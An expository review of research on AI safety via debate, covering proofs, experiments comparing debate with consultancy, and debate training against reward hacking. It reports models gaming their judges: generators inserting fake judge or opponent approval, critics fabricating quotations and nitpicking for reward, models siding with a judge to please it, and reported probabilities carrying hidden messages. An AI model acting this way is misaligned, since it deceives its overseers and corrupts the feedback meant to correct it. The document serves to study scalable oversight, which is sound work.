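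The judge can also use the numbers to see which subclaims Bob doubts. If he gives four subclaims 98% and a fifth 40%, the judge should examine the fifth. In the example with ten ranges, he gave every subclaim 90%, so the judge learns only that he thinks there is a factor somewhere. Even when one subclaim stands out, the judge doesn't learn why Bob chose 40%. He might have done a calculation, noticed a resemblance to earlier cases, or relied on an irrelevant cue such as the length of the subclaim, and the rules would score the number the same way in each case.

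The probabilities Bob reports may not be his real beliefs. The theorem requires only that Alice can't, on average, tell them from the truth, and Bob's strategy in the proof is tailored to a particular Alice. If she is bad at spotting errors about statistics, he can make them without losing anything. Reported probabilities can also carry a hidden message, as Holland and colleagues showed for a version of doubly-efficient debate.

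The newer protocol by Li and colleagues doesn't use Bob's probabilities. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random for further debate, with odds that depend only on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies favour the drug when most don't. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so picking one of the 66 at random exposes her at least 26% of the time, and ten separate debates would expose her at least once about 95% of the time.

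Longer arguments take more work to check. If ρ is 4 and the debate splits claims five times in succession, a single debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie. Debate still takes far less work than following every branch, which would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims if each split produced 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such an argument if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions.

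Their guarantee holds for every individual question, while prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average. Bob doesn't need to know, or even suspect, which subclaims are false. But this also means the protocol doesn't use his hunches, and the judge learns nothing about them.

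## Do debates help judges find the right answer?

The proofs about debate assume idealised debaters and judges, so researchers need experiments to find out how real ones behave. Most experiments use people or existing language models as debaters, without training them to win, and measure how often a judge picks the right answer. To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, they usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed.

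### A story the judge hasn't read

Several experiments use QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether short debates helped people answer such questions. They published one paper on single-turn debates and another on two-turn debates, and reported in both that debate did not help.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later gave debaters a clearer advantage over judges by letting only the debaters read the source text. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant, and more accurate with skilled human debaters than with weak AI ones.

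*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts. Two models that could read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a person or weaker model that couldn't read the story chose between them. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Debate again helped, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Human judges did better than model judges in every version of the experiment.

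In these experiments the expert's advantage was a text it could quote, which ensured that good grounds for the right answer existed in words. If a question asks why a captain turned his ship around and the story mentions a distress call, the honest debater only has to find that sentence and show it to the judge. A nurse who senses an infection has no such sentence to show. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that access to a text is a limited kind of expertise, and that their result may not apply to differences in skill.

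If a debate makes a judge more accurate, the judge must have learned something useful from it. That needn't have been the debater's own reasons for believing an answer, because Khan and colleagues assigned each debater the answer it argued for.

### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone. The earlier benefit may therefore have come more from debaters quoting text the judge couldn't see than from testing anyone's reasoning.

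Consultancy can also look worse than it should. Suppose a consultant that chooses its own answer is right 80% of the time, and the judge always believes it. The judge will then be right 80% of the time too. If the experimenters instead make the consultant defend the wrong answer in half the cases, the same judge will be right only 50% of the time, and debate will look better by comparison.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the models choose which position to argue. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or an abstract logic puzzle and defends its solution. In the debate version, a critic also says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

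Elasky and colleagues didn't score the judges by accuracy, because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. They calculated a score called F1 separately for correct and incorrect solutions:

F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c)

In the F1 score for correct solutions, a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b is the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and c is the number of correct ones it rejects. The final score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for the correct solutions but 0 for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

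The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves, instead of just summarising what they had read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, with consultancy | Judge checks, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
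| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, so the gains in the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

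In the successful pairs, the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge treated what it said as testimony rather than checking it. Because each pair met both conditions or neither, these five pairs can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues point out that the successful pairs were also the most capable.

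Most of the benefit came from the critic's first speech. In 94–99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. The later exchanges, in which debaters might have exposed each other's weak reasons, did not measurably change the verdicts. They might still matter if developers used the debates for training.

Useful criticisms in these experiments gave the judge something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. A critic with only a hunch that the program was wrong could not provide this. Even when a critic gave a failing input, that input may not have been its original reason for disagreeing, because the critic had to commit to agreeing or disagreeing before writing its speech.

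### People who change their minds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions were about technologies that most people know little about. One asked about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false answer was that it funded research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

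Some participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others talked with a single consultant, which argued for either the true or the false answer. The main comparison includes 172 of the 507 participants.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
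| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% and 68% | 57% and 73% |

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement might have happened anyway. But if people had just been guessing again, they would have abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. After a debate, 35% of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After consultancy, 41% of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 44% of those who had been right.

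The final scores alone are weaker evidence. Even if debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap as large as that between 53 of 92 and 39 of 80 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

To test whether people learned something they could use elsewhere, Carro and colleagues also had another 89 participants read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, but the result was not clearly better than guessing. If debates gave people a good grasp of the topic, we would expect a clearer improvement.

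Combining judgements helped more. When the researchers put participants into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident participants raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Language models gained less from judging debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of the facts already. This would also explain why model judges benefited from debate when Khan and colleagues hid the story from them.

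The researchers also told some model judges to adopt a true or false belief about the general topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they read strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief might just have been following the first instruction.

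### Mistakes a debater can exploit

An occasional random mistake by the judge does limited damage. If a judge gets one claim in 100 wrong at random, a debate that is decided by a single claim will go wrong about 1% of the time. But if the judge always gets the same kind of claim wrong, a dishonest debater can steer every debate towards a claim of that kind.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) address this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err 10% of the time, a majority vote errs only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all err on the same claims.

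Carro and colleagues found some support for this with model judges. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not vote significantly more accurately than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in the mixed panels had also been assigned different personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

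People make systematic errors too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Both debaters worked from the same facts. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, a logical fallacy or an attempt to anchor the judge to early information. The researchers gave these rhetorical tricks to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others.

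On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish its effect. The researchers had screened the debates in advance, keeping a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges towards the side using the trick and none the other way. The average therefore applies to rhetoric selected because it worked on model judges, and ordinary padding or jargon may have less effect. The test is still relevant because training could select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way.

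Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A judge can be swayed by something they don't notice, like the shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings, so an overseer might not find the real cause of a verdict in the judge's explanation.

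### Defending an opinion

Assigning sides makes accuracy easy to measure, but a debater may be defending something it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore measured the debaters' opinions first. They asked four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated these questions, each arguing both for and against its own opinion.

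All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This may be because a debater argues better when it can use its real reasons, or because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to share the debaters' opinions. The judge chose the same side of a question about 84.5% of the time, whichever debater argued for it, so shared opinions could have helped the debaters win even if their arguments were no better. In fact, another model rated the arguments against a debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant than the arguments for it.

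The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. It also didn't compare a debater's arguments with whatever had produced the debater's opinion. In a further test, the researchers described a judge who would disagree with the models, then let the models choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side. A model that chooses a position to please the judge gives the judge little idea of why it held its original opinion.

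### Experts who see more than they can describe

A better test of grounds an expert cannot state would use an expert whose advantage is perceptual or intuitive. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) comes close. Two models that can see an image answer a question about it. If they disagree, each defends its own answer to a judge, a language model that cannot see the image.

On these disputed questions, the weakest of the four debaters was right 30.7% of the time when it answered alone. In its matches, the judge was right 46.5% of the time with consultancy and 59.3% with debate. The strongest debater was right 55.0% of the time alone, and in its matches the judge was right 59.9% of the time with consultancy and 60.5% with debate. So when the debater was already fairly good, adding an opponent improved the judge's accuracy very little over consultancy.

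The judge was also more capable than the word "novice" suggests. It was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a strong reasoning model, while each debater had 7 billion parameters. It could reject both answers to a multiple-choice question. Some of the improvement may have come from the judge's own reasoning about the descriptions it received.

The experiment doesn't test grounds that can't be put into words, mainly because of those descriptions. Each debater wrote a detailed description of the image, and the judge checked the debater's arguments against that description. If a debater recognises a husky by a pattern it can't describe, the judge never learns about that pattern. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with a false description.

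There seem to be few or no debate experiments in which the expert can't describe its advantage at all. A model trained on votes for short stories would be a good subject, since it predicts the votes much better than any stated criteria do. Researchers could let it defend its predictions and see whether the judge's accuracy improved. They could then remove the features it named from the stories to test whether its predictions depended on them.

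Chess offers an informal example, because strong players often sense that a move is good before they can justify it. *Deception Chess* describes a single game in which a fairly weak player faced a stronger computer program with advice from three better players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

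That adviser had earned some of the player's trust by accident. At one point the adviser thought a certain queen move was the best available and, to mislead the player, made up a warning that the queen might get trapped there. The player moved the queen elsewhere. A chess program later showed that the queen could indeed have been trapped, and that the player's move was the best one.

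## What does training on debate change in what models say?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way of training models, but most experiments have used debaters that weren't trained to win. Training them to win might teach them to give better reasons, or to sound convincing without them.

Developers already train models with *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which a model earns a reward when a second model, the judge, approves of its answers. This is useful for tasks that no program can check, but it often leads to reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether adding a critic prevents this.

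### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

A single Gemini model played two roles. As the generator, it solved a competition-style mathematics problem and wrote up its solution. As the critic, it wrote a short critique of that solution. The judge, a smaller Gemini model that stayed the same throughout training, read both and decided whether the final answer was correct.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. The generator's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. In both roles, the model also wrote a chain of thought that neither the judge nor the opponent could see.

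The researchers compared this with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The final model also outperformed its judge, which could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself. But the gain of 2.1 percentage points is modest, and it comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, though they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation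 treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and may train past it. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, but without one it fell as training went on, even though the judge approved of more and more solutions.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer when it had a critic's help. The researchers measured its reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

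(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. The judge's score and the generator's average reward are then both 0.69. If the generator learns to make every solution look right, the judge might accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The generator's average reward would rise to 0.96 and the judge's score would fall to 0.20, although the generator would be no better at mathematics. Something like this happened when the judge worked alone.

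### How the solutions changed

Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments as if it were the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary receives letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunchtime we know only that letter 8 is done. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters?

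The generator answered 128, the number of possible sets of letters from 1 to 7 still in the pile. It assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or the letter might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and adding these over all the sets gives 704.

After its solution, the generator added that the opponent could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the argument easily. It also called its reasoning "exceptionally legible (done)". The researchers had told it that its reasoning needed to be exceptionally legible to win. The judge accepted 128.

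With a critic, the generator no longer relied on these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the solutions became easier to check. The researchers didn't measure that, and they told the judge to decide by the final answer, even if the reasoning was flawed.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this rule also makes the judge's work harder. A judge that finds a mistake in a solution can't reject the answer on that basis, because the answer may still be right. The judge has to solve the problem itself to find out.

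### What the critics learned to write

Some critics learned to find steps that the generator had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest value of a product. It looked for the point where a related cubic equation could first have three solutions, but it used a test that some equations with only one solution also pass. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one solution at the point the generator had chosen. The judge checked this, agreed, and rejected the answer.

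The generator answered about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge could easily have missed the error without help. The critique gave the judge something to check, but it didn't show how the critic had noticed the problem, because any account of that was in the hidden chain of thought.

Critics also learned to nitpick. They complained, for instance, that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints rarely won a majority of the verdicts but sometimes won a few, which earned the critic part of the reward. In another debate, the generator correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and separately checked a special case. The critic called this check a contradiction and declared the solution wrong. The judge went through the algebra and rejected the objection.

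In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it received a higher reward when the judge ruled against the generator. Critics given a more adversarial instruction ended up behaving the same way.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. The model could therefore have been more informative than it was in ordinary debate, where the critic's claim that a solution is wrong reveals little about whether the model could tell that the solution was right.

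Two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accept this in a post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so a critic that lies can still be doing its job. That makes sense if the aim is a model that gives correct answers, but it poorly suits an overseer who wants to read the debate to find out what an answer was based on.

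### Word limits and numbered steps

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. The critic also used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw.

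The researchers think that training on debate will lead the critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Word limits kept the judge reliable in this setting, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake and may have made some critiques less clear.

Making the reasoning look more orderly didn't help either. In a test without a critic, the researchers asked the generator to write its solution as short numbered steps, which should have been easier for the judge to check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. They didn't study these solutions in detail, so we don't know whether the steps were easier to follow.

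Critics made bolder false claims when the judge was weaker. When the judge could not write a chain of thought and had to respond in fewer than 50 words, critics made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. The critics' valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

Letting the generator reply made this judge more reliable and the generator more accurate. With a reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But the replies were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, and much of what the debaters wrote was not what the researchers had hoped for.

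### Why other experiments came out differently

Earlier debate training used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that also appears in several of the experiments without training. The researchers assigned each debater one of two answers, so it had to defend the wrong one half the time. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a significant improvement. Neither study tested whether debate makes a model better at producing its own answers, which is what Kenton and colleagues wanted to know.

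Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a Qwen model as both generator and critic on competition mathematics, with a smaller Llama model as judge. The generator became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained with an answer key. During training, the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often.

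The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected and let it speak last.

The generator was able to improve even though the judge was rejecting correct answers, because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts a right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one never. The average reward is then 0.1, so right answers earn 0.1 more than average and wrong ones 0.1 less, and training still favours right answers. If the judge accepted all eight, every reward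 would equal the average and the generator would learn nothing from them.

Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But if the critic wins every debate, the model is never rewarded, which may be why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit.

The two experiments also differed in how much the model had left to learn. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think Wells and colleagues handicapped it for this reason, limiting each piece of writing to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems. Wells and colleagues warn against reading too much into their accuracy results, because they show only one random seed and had put more work into the instructions for debate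 than for the comparison.

A third group studied selection instead of training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side kept only its most successful attempts. If a debater draws n attempts at random from a pool of N and keeps the one the judge likes best, it keeps the attempt of rank k, counting from the worst, with probability

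(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the best attempt has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Selecting attempts this way lets researchers strengthen one side of the debate at a time without any training.

The problems involved programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most persuasive critiques added almost nothing, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. Letting the generator reply helped with programming and the puzzles but hurt with the proofs, where giving the model more time to think worked better than debate.

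| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Harder competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Room to improve | Considerable | Little | Considerable, because they chose problems the model usually failed |
| How debaters improved | Training, with a word limit for the critic | Training, with the last word for the critic | Selection among existing attempts |
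| Generator's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose | Usually rose when there was a critic |
| Effect on the judge | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more correct answers | Harder to exploit on programming and proofs |

The studies disagree about whether the critic needs to improve. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that debate with an unchanging critic did no better than training without a critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic worked about as well as an optimised one. Both findings could be right, because choosing among 50 existing answers can't teach a generator a trick that works on every problem, but long training can, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter it. Gould and colleagues suggest that an optimised critic might become useful once the generator has learned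 to exploit the fixed one.

These experiments used fairly simple debates. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which one debater bets against the other's probabilities. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### A persuasive counterexample

On the programming problems, the most effective critiques usually gave an input on which the program would fail. One problem was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network, and the generator's program used a wrong formula. Gould and colleagues published two critiques of this program. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after reading the weaker critique and no chance after reading the stronger one.

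Both critiques used the example of a centre with two points attached, for which the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also arrived at 6 and described the formula as right by accident. The stronger one gave the correct number as 4, so the formula was wrong.

The correct number is 5. The first step reaches one of the outer points and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other outer point then takes three more steps on average, because half of the attempts go back to the point already visited. So the judge was right to reject the formula, but the critique that persuaded it contained a false calculation. Picking the more persuasive critique improved the verdict but did not give the judge a sound reason for it.

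### How much depends on the judge?

Better judges might solve some of these problems. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small Qwen models on school mathematics without critics, using eight judges in 12 combinations. With a three-billion-parameter judge, the approval rate for the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, but the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge from the same family, approval rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

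Wang measured how badly training had fooled a judge by

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and FPR is the share it accepted later. If a judge began by rejecting 80% of wrong answers and later rejected only 40%, h would be 0.5. It came to about 0.82 for the three-billion-parameter judge in this example and 0.37 for the larger one. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less badly fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

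But Wang couldn't separate the judge's own ability from its advantage over the model being trained. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as that model, so the study provides little evidence about overseers weaker than the model. Size alone didn't determine h either, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of seven or eight billion parameters, depending on their model family.

Writing out all the steps doesn't help if the judge doesn't check them. One of the solutions that fooled the largest Qwen judge was completely legible. It listed 5 pictures drawn by Randy, 8 by Peter and 28 by Quincy, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

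Models trained with a more careful judge may just learn to deceive more carefully. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary judges with judges that reason before giving a verdict. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from a stronger judge by learning to write deceptive outputs, which also worked on established benchmarks and on judges as strong as GPT-4.1. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that, with enough training, a model will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process counteracts this.

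Debate may partly compensate for a weak judge, since the generator's replies made up for much of the weakened judge's disadvantage in one experiment. The judge's strength therefore matters but doesn't fully determine the outcome. We can be less confident about human judges, because every judge in these training experiments was a language model.

### Disclosure or persuasion?

One argument for debate is that bad reasons are less likely to win when an opponent can attack them. Without an opponent, the generator could win by writing that its solution was easy to follow. An opponent that objected to skipped steps gave it more reason to write them out. In mathematics, a good argument for an answer may well be the one that produced it, so pressing the model to justify its answer can also reveal its grounds.

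Training can also change the grounds themselves. Kenton and colleagues told some generators to give wrong answers while appearing to be correct. At first, the models sometimes revealed the instruction in the solution shown to the judge, with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, they ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. They stopped mentioning the instruction because they had stopped following it, which is much better than learning to hide it. But the same change occurred in training without a critic, so the critic wasn't needed for it. An instruction is also a milder test than a goal the model has learned.

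The case against debate training is that the reward depends on the judge's verdicts, not on how the generator reached its answer. If one model derives an answer and another recognises it from similar problems, but both write the same solution, they receive the same reward. Training therefore favours a faithful account of the model's reasoning only if that account is also more convincing to the judge.

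Persuasive habits may also be easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that the rewards a model earned from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than those from an answer key. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A phrase that sways the judge can therefore work again on problems where the reasons for the earlier answer don't apply.

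The problem is worse when a reasoner can't state its grounds. Suppose the nurse who senses infections says in a debate only that the baby seems ill. The critic replies that this is unjustified, and the nurse wins 20% of the verdicts. If the nurse gives a textbook reason unrelated to the original feeling, the share rises to 70%. These numbers are invented, but critics in the DeepMind experiment did learn to attack unjustified claims, and the judge found those attacks convincing. Rewarding debaters for winning would teach the nurse to make up a reason, even when the warning was right and the nurse truly couldn't explain it.

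Changing the rules could reduce this pressure. A debater could earn credit for admitting it has only a hunch, and the judge could then ask about the hunch's track record. Wells and colleagues propose penalising the critic when the generator can show a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would produce a robust game or whether subtler problems would keep appearing.

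### What a test of faithfulness would measure

None of these training studies measured whether models' explanations were more faithful after debate training than before. They measured the accuracy of answers and, in most cases, of verdicts. Researchers also read some transcripts, which show what debaters wrote but not whether they chose their answers for the reasons they gave.

A simple first test would be to count how often the critic concludes in its hidden chain of thought that a solution is correct but calls it wrong in the visible critique, and to see whether this becomes more common during training. The hidden text may be incomplete, but a clear contradiction would be good evidence that the critic was arguing for something it didn't believe.

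To test the generator, researchers would have to change something that affects its answers and check whether its explanations mention the change. Suppose that before training, a misleading hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the explanations mention the hint in 20 of those cases. After training, the hint changes only 10 answers, and the explanations mention it in 5. The model now follows the hint without mentioning it in 5 cases instead of 20, which is an improvement. But its explanations are no more faithful, since they still omit the hint in half the cases where it changes the answer.

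The same test would need to include models trained with the judge alone and models trained with an answer key. Otherwise, a change might be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than the critic.

Testing grounds that a model can't state is harder, because researchers need to know what those grounds are. They could train a model on thousands of examples that follow a faint pattern, then confirm that it uses the pattern but can't describe it. Next, they would train the model on debate and ask people who had read its debates to predict its answers to new questions, including some where the pattern and the model's stated reasons lead to different answers. If debate revealed the pattern, these readers should predict the model's answers better than people who had read only the explanations it gave before debate training.

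## Does training solutions to be checkable make them readable?

In Google DeepMind's debate training, the judge never changed, so the generator had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Prover-verifier games* train the judge and have no critic. One model, the *prover*, writes an answer and a justification for it, while a weaker model, the *verifier*, learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

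*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. A good verifier is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince it that the answer is yes when it is, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it that the answer is yes when it is no.

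Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier will make the best use of any information in the prover's messages, so a prover whose goal is always to get a yes does best to send messages that contain none. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, the prover has to meet whatever standard of evidence the verifier has set. The game then settles into a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader's strategy is the best available given that the follower will respond as well as possible. Anil and colleagues proved that the players are in such an equilibrium exactly when they have found a complete and sound way of checking answers.

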